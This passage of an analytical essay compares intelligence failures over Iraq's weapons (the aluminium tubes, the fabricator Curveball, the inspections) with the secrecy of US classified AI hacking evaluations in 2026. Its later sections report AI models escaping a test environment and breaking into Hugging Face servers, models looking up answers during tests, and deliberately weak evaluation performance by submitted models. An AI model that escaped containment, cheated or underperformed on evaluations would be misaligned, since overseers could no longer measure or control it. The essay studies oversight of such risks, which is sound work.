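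The clearest sign that an agency anticipated what policymakers wanted came from the Energy Department, which was right about the tubes. One of its analysts told the commission that nobody had pressed the department to agree that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny it. A former senior intelligence officer said the department's position had "made sense politically but not substantively". The commission reported both remarks but still found no politicisation. That finding is hard to accept here if politicisation includes bending a judgment to avoid an unwelcome answer.

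Analysts also had reasons to conform that came from their managers rather than from politicians. Some at the CIA's weapons centre said that managers rewarded the accepted view of Iraq, and two who pressed for reassessments after the invasion had to leave. In a 2004 survey, 17 per cent of the centre's analysts said that some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23 per cent of all CIA analysts. This suggests that the problem extended beyond work on Iraq.

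### Would better analysis have given a different answer?

Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, called the assessments of Iraq not only wrong but "unreasonable", according to the Associated Press' *Senate report*. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures for the CIA, disagreed, arguing in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the agencies had drawn a sensible inference from Iraq's past behaviour that happened to be false. Their real fault, in his view, was excessive certainty. They had relied much more on plausibility than on specific evidence, and had not told their readers so. He thought better methods would mainly have made them less confident.

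Jervis also doubted that politics was the main cause. Foreign intelligence services whose governments opposed the war had believed much the same about Iraq's weapons. The CIA also largely resisted White House pressure over supposed links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, where that pressure was strongest. The agreement among foreign services is weaker evidence than it looks, because the commission found that the services had shared many of the same reports, so their judgments were not independent. The CIA's resistance is stronger evidence, although Jervis allowed that a wish to avoid conflict with policymakers might have contributed to the agencies' overconfidence.

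His argument is weaker for the tubes than for the estimate as a whole. The commission described the tubes' suitability for rockets as a technical question whose answer the agencies knew or could have found out. A careful comparison with the Nasser 81 would have made rockets the more likely explanation, rather than only reducing confidence in the centrifuge theory. By their own account, the CIA and the DIA would then have had no basis for concluding that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

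They might not have concluded that the programme was dead. The State Department's intelligence bureau, which came closest to the truth, still believed that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making "at least a limited effort" to keep the means of building them. It wrote that Iraq might be pursuing a full programme, but it found the evidence inadequate to support that judgment and declined to predict when Iraq could have a bomb.

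## Curveball and Iraq's own conduct

American analysts could have settled the dispute over the aluminium tubes by looking up the dimensions of an Iraqi rocket. Their claims about biological weapons were harder to check, because most of the new evidence came from one Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany whom they could not interview. The man, whom American officials codenamed Curveball, made up a story about factories on lorries that produced biological agents and moved around to avoid inspectors. Largely because of his account, the October 2002 estimate judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War.

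The agencies also depended on Iraq, because only Iraqi officials knew what had happened to the weapons it once had. Iraq had destroyed them in secret, and it had lied so often about its weapons that few governments believed its later denials.

### An informant nobody had checked

American intelligence learned of Curveball, a chemical engineer, in early 2000. German intelligence officers questioned him and sent the results to the DIA's human intelligence service, which passed almost 100 of his reports to other American agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. Curveball said that Iraq had moved production into vehicles in 1995, that one unit was making agents by 1997, and that he had been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers. According to the WMD Commission, the Germans would not let American officers question him and said this was because he refused to speak to Americans.

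Intelligence officers validate an informant by trying to establish whether he had the access he claims, what his motives are, and whether a hostile service controls him. The DIA's officers did not try to do this for Curveball. They told the commission that they were only a "conduit", and that analysts validated a source by deciding that his information was credible. But analysts could judge only whether Curveball's story was consistent and technically possible, not whether he had worked where he said he had. The DIA's lack of access to Curveball does not excuse it, because the CIA routinely tried to check informants it could not meet.

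CIA analysts found Curveball's reports detailed and consistent with earlier intelligence, so the 2002 estimate described him as "credible". The analysts apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would have thought they were vouching for him.

The agencies' wording became firmer, though they had little new evidence from anyone but Curveball. In December 2000 they wrote that they could not confirm Iraq had produced biological agents. In October 2001 the CIA's weapons centre judged that Iraq was still producing at least three such agents. By September 2002 George Tenet, the head of the CIA, was telling senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production units.

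### The warnings and where they stopped

Several people raised doubts about Curveball before the war. The WMD Commission traced what happened to each warning.

| Date | Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | An American officer met Curveball to see whether he had been exposed to a biological agent. Curveball had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none | The officer told CIA colleagues informally. Supervisors received an email about it on 4 February 2003 |
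| Early 2001 | The Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him | The CIA's biological weapons analysts learned of this, but analysts at other agencies did not |
| 2001 | Two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures showed a wall across the route his lorries supposedly took | Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites |
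| April 2002 | Another foreign service wrote that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it believed much of what he reported | CIA analysts still trusted his information |
| Autumn 2002 | A German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be a fabricator | The division chief said he told three CIA offices |
| December 2002 | An officer in the same division argued that nobody had properly vetted him | The weapons centre's analyst won the argument |
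| January 2003 | The CIA's station in Germany warned that nobody could verify his reports | His claims stayed in the Secretary of State's speech to the United Nations |

The division chief told the commission that he had thought the lunch conversation was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other sources and could not imagine that Curveball was "it". The estimate had not made clear how much it relied on Curveball. An officer who doubted him therefore had little reason to think the matter urgent, and the analysts who knew how important he was discounted the doubts.

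In the December argument, the officer who distrusted Curveball pointed out that his information had improved over time and then dried up once he had the right to stay in Germany. The weapons centre's analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The senior aide who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case, and his written summary played down the objections. It was understandable to rely on the person who knew the reports best, but her assessments depended on them, so she was not well placed to judge independently whether Curveball was honest.

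Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, used Curveball's claims at the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The division chief said he had warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, and had mentioned the problem to Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. Both denied it. McLaughlin later wrote that he would "never have permitted" using the material if he had known it came from a likely fabricator. The commission could not reconcile these accounts. It was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but it found that people softened their criticism when they put it in writing or passed it to more senior officials. It found no evidence that CIA leaders had told Powell.

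In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, Curveball's German handlers called his information vague, mostly second-hand and impossible to confirm, and said they had made clear to the Americans that they could not verify it. The handlers had good reason to distance themselves from the mistake, and the commission had not interviewed them. But a January 2003 message from the CIA's station supports their main point, reporting that the Germans had been unable to verify his claims. Even so, the German service officially stood by his reports and agreed to their public use, as long as nobody named it as the source.

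### How one story came to look like several

The 2002 estimate attributed its claims about the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources". Apart from Curveball, there were three sources, who had supplied one report each. The first was another asylum seeker, who contradicted his own statement in October 2003. The second came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group. The DIA warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report or attach the warning to it, and analysts were using the report again by July. A DIA official who knew about the warning attended two meetings to check Powell's speech without realising that some of the material came from this source. The third had described fermenters on lorries and railway cars. The commission's public report gives few details about him but describes all three as "problematic".

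The number of separate informants matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 30 per cent chance of lying. If four people independently tell the same story, the chance that all four are lying is less than 1 per cent. If one person tells it in 100 reports, the chance that this person is lying is still 30 per cent, because a single lie could account for all the reports.

Much of the other apparent confirmation also led back to Curveball. The CIA was reassured by a 2001 meeting at which several allied services had judged his core reporting reliable, but at least one other service had been receiving his reports too. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* notes that American contractors had also reproduced the design he described and concluded that "it works". That showed someone could build such a factory, but not that Iraq had done so.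 Satellite pictures confirmed that some buildings stood where he said they did, but he could have known that without having seen any secret work inside them.

The commission found that Curveball influenced assessments beyond the mobile factories, even in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. After the invasion, troops found two unusual trailers, which the CIA described as probable mobile biological weapons plants. Curveball looked at photographs and identified components like those he had described. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were "almost certainly" for making hydrogen.

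Once CIA analysts could investigate in Iraq, they found that Curveball had fabricated his story. His employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the project began. The people he named as its designers had never heard of him. Travel records confirmed that he had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident. By October 2003 the investigating analysts considered his reports "all false", but CIA managers were slow to admit it, partly because they hoped to question him first. The Germans gave the CIA access to him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and in May the agency formally withdrew his reports. It suspected that he had lied to gain asylum and found no sign that the Iraqi National Congress had coached him.

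Before the war, the agencies could not have interviewed Curveball's employer or family. But they did have the satellite picture of the wall, and they could have told policymakers that nearly all the evidence for mobile factories came from one man whose account they had not checked.

### What Britain found about its own sources

British intelligence had made similar mistakes. In July 2004 a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, published its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Butler Review, 2004). Baroness Symons (2004), a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the review had found that checks after the war threw doubt on a high proportion of Britain's human sources and their reports. The review also found serious flaws in a foreign intelligence service's reporting on Iraqi production of biological agents, and this reporting almost certainly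 came from Curveball.

The best-known doubtful report was behind the British government's public claim that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) had received it from an established source whose information on other subjects had proved sound, but he was passing on what someone else had told him. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a later British public inquiry, SIS had warned readers that this new contact had links to the Iraqi opposition. The source's record showed that he passed on information honestly, but it was poor evidence that his contact was telling the truth.

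In July 2003 SIS also withdrew two reports from September 2002, one of which had been important in the last stages of writing the government's public dossier on Iraq. After the war, its officers had interviewed the supposed source, who denied supplying the information. The Iraq Inquiry found that Tony Blair, the prime minister, and Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, learned of the withdrawal only through the Butler review.

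Secrecy had made this error harder to catch. To protect its source, SIS withheld one report from Brian Jones and his staff, technical specialists in defence intelligence who doubted some of the dossier's claims. Their superiors had seen the report and thought it justified the government's certainty. The Butler committee, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, found that the restriction had kept the report from the few people able to form a rounded technical judgment of its significance.

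### Why Iraq behaved as if it were guilty

After the Gulf War, the UN ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Iraq Survey Group, which questioned captured officials and studied Iraqi documents, published its main findings in 2004. It found that Iraq at first declared only part of its chemical and missile programmes and tried to hide its nuclear and biological ones. Iraqi leaders had expected sanctions to last no more than three years and had underestimated the inspectors.

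The inspections were much more thorough than Iraq had expected. In July 1991 Saddam Hussein ordered his son-in-law, Husayn Kamil, to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons, and Iraq failed to document what it had destroyed. The destruction removed most of the evidence that Iraq had broken the rules, along with the evidence that it was now obeying them. Amir al-Sa'adi, a presidential adviser, later compared the harm this decision did to Iraq with the harm done by invading Kuwait.

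Iraq was still concealing a biological weapons plant at Al-Hakam. In early 1995 inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use. That August Husayn Kamil fled to Jordan, and Iraqi leaders feared what he would reveal. They admitted that Iraq had produced biological agents in bulk, and they handed over a large collection of documents. UN inspectors supervised the destruction of Al-Hakam in 1996. The Iraq Survey Group judged that this effectively ended Iraq's large-scale biological weapons ambitions.

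A CIA review called *Misreading Intentions*, dated January 2006, examined why American analysts had not recognised this change. The National Security Archive's *The CIA Iraq 'mea culpa'* (2012) announced its release almost six years later. The reviewers concluded that Iraq had adopted a policy of disclosure and better cooperation after Kamil's flight. They wrote that Iraq's statements by the end of 1995 were "for the most part, accurate" (quoted in the National Security Archive's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq*, 2012). Analysts had not spent enough time considering whether Iraq's conduct had really changed.

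Their suspicion was reasonable up to a point. Each admission proved that an earlier denial had been false and that inspectors had missed something important. Analysts were therefore right to reduce their estimate of the detection probability of past inspections. But every item that Iraq disclosed and destroyed also left it with less to hide, and they gave this too little weight. The CIA's reviewers wrote that "clumsy but genuine" Iraqi moves towards openness had seemed to confirm that Iraq could and would conceal evidence, according to extracts published by Time. Iraq also tried to save face when it disclosed things it had previously hidden. Such attempts to close the matter "reinvigorated the hunt", according to a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?*

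Iraqi leaders wrongly took the increased scrutiny that followed their admissions as further evidence that the inspections were political and would never lead to the end of sanctions. They saw less reason to cooperate, and their reluctance gave the inspectors further grounds for suspicion. According to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, Saddam Hussein also misjudged American intentions, partly because he greatly overestimated the CIA's spying ability.

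Pride and fear of neighbouring states also encouraged Iraq to be evasive. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* describes Saddam Hussein as trying to satisfy the inspectors with as little foreign intrusion and loss of face as possible. Senior Iraqi officials regarded Iran as their main enemy in the region, and Saddam believed that chemical weapons and missiles had saved his government during the 1980–88 war with Iran. The Survey Group thought that even imaginary weapons could deter an enemy. Proving to the inspectors that Iraq had none would also have revealed this to Iran.

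The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild some of Iraq's banned weapons once sanctions ended, and that he had told scientists in 1991 to "preserve plans in their minds". A leader with that intention would have reason to obstruct inspectors even if he had no weapons to hide. Western governments were therefore probably right to distrust his intentions, but they could infer little from them about what weapons he had.

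The evidence about Saddam Hussein's intentions is weaker than the evidence that the weapons were gone. The investigators found no written plan to rebuild them and relied heavily on prisoners who feared prosecution, some of whom blamed people who were dead or had fled. The investigators compared the prisoners' statements with one another and with captured documents, but several officials had only inferred what Saddam wanted.

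### What the inspectors found in 2002–2003

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, hours before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them resume intrusive inspections for almost four years. A review group led by Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, later found that American analysis before the war had relied heavily on information acquired before late 1998 and on untested, long-held assumptions.

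On 16 September 2002 Iraq offered to readmit the inspectors "without conditions". The White House called the offer "a return to form", since Iraq had made such promises before and then imposed conditions. In October a US official, quoted by the military news service DVIDS, said Iraq had largely succeeded in hiding the extent of its programmes from inspectors.

Inspections resumed on 27 November. By the time the UN withdrew its staff on 18 March 2003, its chemical, biological and missile inspectors had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, according to their report to the Security Council that May. Nuclear inspectors from the IAEA had made more than 200 further visits. The UN teams found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its weapons programmes and no significant quantities of banned weapons. They did find missiles that exceeded the permitted 150-kilometre range, and supervised the destruction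 of many of them. The WMD Commission wrote that Iraq's deployment of such missiles was "just about the only thing" the agencies had got right.

Despite this, the CIA repeated in a paper that November that the biological programme was stronger than before the Gulf War. In February 2003 it listed 21 biological agents that it thought Iraq could use against invading troops.

Analysts were already treating failed searches by UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate of the 1990s, as evidence that Iraq was hiding mobile factories. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote of the factories that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". This was backwards, because the failed searches could only make it less likely that the factories existed.

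American analysts made the same mistake with Iraqi communications. In 2002 they intercepted messages about complying with inspections and took them for instructions to hide weapons, according to OODA Loop, which cites a later Pentagon study.

Some of the inspectors' statements seemed to support the American view. Hans Blix, who led the UN teams, said in January 2003 that Iraq appeared not to have genuinely accepted disarmament, "not even today". VOA, the American government broadcaster, quoted him in *The United Nations Report* (2003) and asked what had happened to Iraq's missing VX nerve agent and anthrax. But Blix was criticising Iraq's cooperation, and a gap in the records did not show that the material still existed. The Carnegie Endowment suggested that analysts may have assumed that anything Iraq could not prove it had destroyed was still there and still usable. Iraq could not provide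 that proof because it had kept no proper records of the destruction. Some of the missing chemical weapons would have been of little use anyway. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Guide to Key Findings*, UNSCOM had discovered that Iraq's nerve agents had lost most of their potency as early as 1991.

Under the formula for an empty search, how far analysts should have lowered their confidence depended on how likely they thought the inspectors were to detect a programme. Suppose an analyst was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had an active programme. If the inspections as a whole had a 5 per cent chance of detecting it, finding nothing should have lowered that figure only to about 89.5 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, it should have fallen to about 82 per cent, and with a 90 per cent chance, to about 47 per cent. Finding nothing in very good inspections would not have proved that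 Iraq was disarmed, but it would have left no basis for "high confidence" that Iraq had an active programme.

If each of the 731 visits had given an independent chance of detection of just 1 per cent, the analyst's 90 per cent estimate should have fallen below 1 per cent. But the visits were not independent, because advance warning of inspections could have defeated hundreds of them.

The chance of detection also depended on the size of what the inspectors were looking for. They could have missed a few flasks of bacteria or a box of documents indefinitely. But the 2002 estimate described rebuilt chemical plants and at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents, much of it made in the previous year. An industry of that size, like a large Soviet missile force, would have been harder to hide, so analysts should have given more weight to the several months in which inspectors found no trace of it.

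Curveball's story made the biological part of the estimate harder to disprove, because he said Iraq had put its factories on lorries to hide them from inspectors. Analysts who believed him expected the searches to fail. But he also named a fixed site, Djerf al-Naddaf, that he said the lorries entered and left. The agencies could check that claim without finding a lorry, and satellite pictures showed a wall blocking the lorries' route.

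## The United States' classified testing of AI models

Developers let American officials test the country's AI models directly. This is better access than officials had before the Iraq war, when they could not question Curveball, or in the 1950s, when they could see Soviet missile sites only in photographs. But since June 2026 hardly anyone outside the government has been able to judge how good the tests are. That month President Trump ordered a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) to measure how well models can hack. The government's public testing centre stopped publishing its research, and officials later refused to release the rules under which companies submit models for review.

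### One centre, three names

The Commerce Department's testing centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes the president's preferred term for AI.

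The new names fit a wider change in federal policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as building human values into models, to AI security, such as defending against cyberattacks. The centre has changed its work less than its name, since it still lists biological and chemical risks among the subjects it tests.

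The centre has always depended on voluntary agreements for early access to American models. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the test results, so even before 2026 the public had no guarantee of learning how an American model had performed.

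The centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. A centre short of money and staff is less able to bring out a model's full ability, so it is more likely to miss something.

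In June 2026 the centre was still not established by law, which made it easier for an administration to rename or redirect it. That month the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer might want this because it values competent testing, or because it prefers a voluntary federal scheme to binding rules.

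### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a system for reviewing the most capable models. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA protects civilian networks. The three had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but the order did not mention NIST's testing centre.

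The three bodies first had to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The order does not describe the tests. It also limits the benchmark to hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might never qualify for this review. Other arrangements, such as CAISI's voluntary agreements, cover biological and chemical risks.

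The same process had to set a threshold, the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Any threshold will misclassify some models near it, because test scores vary by chance. Suppose the threshold is success at 60 per cent of hacking tasks and a model's true success rate is 62 per cent. On a test of 100 independent tasks, the model would score below the threshold about 30 per cent of the time. With 1,000 tasks, it would do so about 9 per cent of the time. The government has not disclosed how many tasks its benchmark contains or how it treats scores close to the threshold.

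The order assigns the "determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Pentagon. This most plausibly means that the NSA director decides which models are covered, but it could also mean that the director sets the threshold. In a letter to the White House, Senator Budd's office (2026) interpreted the passage as letting the director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The director does not have to consult the Commerce Department at this stage, although its staff have been testing frontier models since before the new process existed.

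The officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

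The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An ordinary National Intelligence Estimate took six to eight weeks in Sherman Kent's time. Testers can run an automated benchmark much faster than analysts can write an estimate, so 30 days may be plenty for a standard test. The limit is tighter if testers need to build special tools to find out the most the model can do.

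The section ends by stating that it does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to identify the risks. Open models may be another gap, because Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers do not release their code.

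### How voluntary the review is

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict a model by other means. On 12 June, its export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive, according to the *Complaint* (2026) by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that later sued for the framework. Within ninety minutes, Anthropic had suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The complaint states that the government had never used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model. A limited group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the bureau lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

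The complaint also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to government-vetted partners. This is weaker evidence, because Protect Democracy made the claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove.

A company deciding whether to join the voluntary framework would know what had happened to Anthropic. This gives developers a stronger reason to submit their models, so the framework may cover more of them. But the tests may also become less reliable, because a developer has a reason to submit a model that performs below its full ability if a high score for hacking can delay the product or restrict who can buy it.

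### What the government has withheld

In early June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting the testing centre. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, among the officials who gave the instruction, and describes it as a halt until the government had implemented the executive order. The government does not seem to have published the instruction, but the ABC News story confirmed in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre continued testing, as its later assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 shows.

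Some criticism came from the president's own party. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. He supported the NSA's involvement and accepted that foreign governments might try to steal or sabotage American AI. But he argued that published evaluations help other researchers and that businesses had learned from them about security flaws in Chinese models. He asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

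The government finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but did not release it. On 3 August a White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but told reporters "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in the complaint. CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished.

Protect Democracy had requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal documents unless an exemption applies. It sued four agencies on 1 September. The government soon produced 132 pages, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

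In September the government and Protect Democracy agreed to narrow the request to the framework's text, the identity of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the system, and the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse for software flaws. On 30 October, despite this agreement, the government withheld everything it had found, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

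The refusal still revealed some information because the government had to list what it was withholding. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small site that reports on AI, goes through the list of 30 records, which total 60 pages.

| Records | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged government discussions |
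| A draft executive order dated 24 May, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Privileged government discussions |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The government wrote in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This claim is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August, because the exemption covers only information that the government has properly classified. The government may have classified the framework after August, or the official may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

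The messages show that the government was approving trusted partners at least five weeks before the date on its framework. It also seems to have relied on developers for part of the selection, since it told Protect Democracy that the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. The public therefore cannot tell whether officials chose the organisations that most needed early access or mostly approved the developers' existing customers.

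### The reporting line to the White House

In November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The headline on ABC News went further, saying that staff were already reporting there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science and technology advisers.

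Critics fear that the arrangement will politicise the centre's work, and that the White House could change or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closer contact with the president could give a small and neglected office more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a centre with a larger budget could run better tests and still come under pressure over how it describes the results.

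An informal arrangement is harder to examine afterwards than a formal one, because it may leave no record of who asked for what. The Iraq case also suggests that officials may adjust their findings without being told to. An Energy Department analyst recalled that the department had not wanted to contradict the White House before the war, although nobody had pressed it to agree. If CAISI's staff came to believe that the White House disliked alarming results, they might choose easier tests or softer wording. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Reviewers of the Iraq estimate learned much of what they knew about its wording by comparing the classified and public versions. Outsiders cannot make that comparison while the centre publishes nothing about American models.

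### What secrecy protects

Published tests lose their value over time because models can score higher on them without becoming more skilled. People post solutions to public tasks, and those solutions can end up in the training data for later models. A model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Models with internet access can also look up answers during a test, as CAISI found when it searched its own records for cheating.

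Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to aim for a score just below the threshold. But it protects less against a developer who trains a model to do badly at hacking in general, because that model would score poorly even on tasks that nobody outside the government had seen.

Detailed findings could also help attackers. A full evaluation might name the software that a model broke into, or describe the prompts and tools that made it most effective, and criminals with access to the same model could copy the method. A software flaw becomes less dangerous once the software's owner has fixed it and users have installed the fix, so the risk of helping attackers is a stronger reason to delay publishing some findings than to keep them secret permanently. The executive order set up a clearinghouse to find such flaws and coordinate repairs, and the White House launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE.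 However, a technique that makes a model a better hacker could remain dangerous for as long as people can use the model.

These arguments apply much better to some information than to the rest.

| Information | Main reason for secrecy | Why outsiders might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | Developers could train on them | To check that the tasks measure real hacking ability |
| The threshold | Developers could aim just below it | To judge whether it is too high or too low |
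| Detailed findings | Attackers could copy successful methods | To repeat the work and find mistakes |
| Names of trusted partners | Attackers could learn who has the model | To notice favouritism |
| The framework's procedures | Weak, if the text leaves out the threshold | To know who decides, and how |

Protect Democracy wants the government to disclose the procedures, terms, participants and criteria for access, but states that it is not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The government might reasonably object to naming every partner, but withholding a seven-page description of a voluntary procedure is harder to justify, particularly if selected companies have already seen it, as the complaint alleges.

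The order also lets officials share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". A developer could know more about how the government tests its model than independent scientists do. If secrecy is meant to stop developers from gaming the test, what officials tell developers matters more than what they tell the public.

### Who could catch a mistake

The NSA helps to write the benchmark, and its director applies the result. The agency's deep expertise in hacking is a reason to involve it, since the real specialists should have had more say in the dispute over Iraq's tubes. But specialists make mistakes too. The US Army's rocket experts wrongly ruled out rockets as a use for the tubes because they had not looked up the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket. Energy Department analysts could challenge them because they had access to the same evidence, knew the subject and belonged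 to a different agency.

The executive order requires the NSA director to consult several officials, but it gives none of them the right to record dissent that agencies have in a National Intelligence Estimate. The unpublished framework may include such a right. CAISSI's staff would be the obvious people to challenge the NSA on technical points, but the order does not require the director to consult them about which models are covered.

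Security clearances can also exclude the people most likely to notice an error, as when British intelligence kept a report on Iraqi weapons from Brian Jones and his technical specialists in 2002. A classified AI benchmark could have the same problem, since many of the people who know most about testing frontier models work at universities, non-profits and AI companies.

A second team of testers helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it repeats the government's benchmark in the same way, it may miss the same dangerous models. If a few experts with security clearances reran the test, they would find errors in scoring, but they might not discover that the tasks were badly chosen.

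Protect Democracy argues that independent researchers also cannot know whether the government's review tests for the failures they study. One such failure occurred in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 26 August OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two outside organisations it had invited, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis. These reports show that a useful post-mortem can appear within weeks. Comparing them with the government's classified testing is not entirely fair, since describing an attack that is already over carries less risk than describing an ability that criminals could still use.

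The NSA may also have its own interests. It breaks into foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones, so a model that is good at hacking is both a danger and a tool. Three days after the executive order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that gets early access to covered models might prefer a low threshold because it would cover more of them, while the administration's promise not to burden industry might encourage a high one. No public evidence shows that either incentive has affected a decision, and outsiders can't check without knowing the threshold.

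### Judging the tests from outside

According to the public record, the government met its deadline for the framework, and its messages to developers show that it was approving early access to at least one covered model between June and September. CAISSI has had little money and no stable leadership. None of this establishes whether the classified assessments are accurate. The NSA may have assigned far more people to the work than CAISSI has. Its tests may be better than anything the centre used to publish, but they may also contain a basic error that an outside specialist would quickly notice.

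The government's review is voluntary and gives officials no power to block a release, so a developer could skip it or release a model despite a worrying result. A model's release therefore does not mean that it did well in the government's tests. Even if officials announced that they had found no dangerous hacking ability, readers would need to know how likely the tests were to detect it.

The lack of known mistakes also provides little reassurance about the NSA's assessments, because the public would probably not have heard if the agency had misjudged a model.

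Independent researchers can test an AI model themselves, often within days of its release, an advantage that outsiders lacked with Soviet missiles. They could discover that the model is much better at hacking than its developer suggested. But they could not call this a government error without knowing what the government had concluded.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, reports that the heads of the government's AI task force met company leaders on 3 December and set deadlines for four main goals of a non-binding accord signed by Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December. Control standards and board reviews have January deadlines, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

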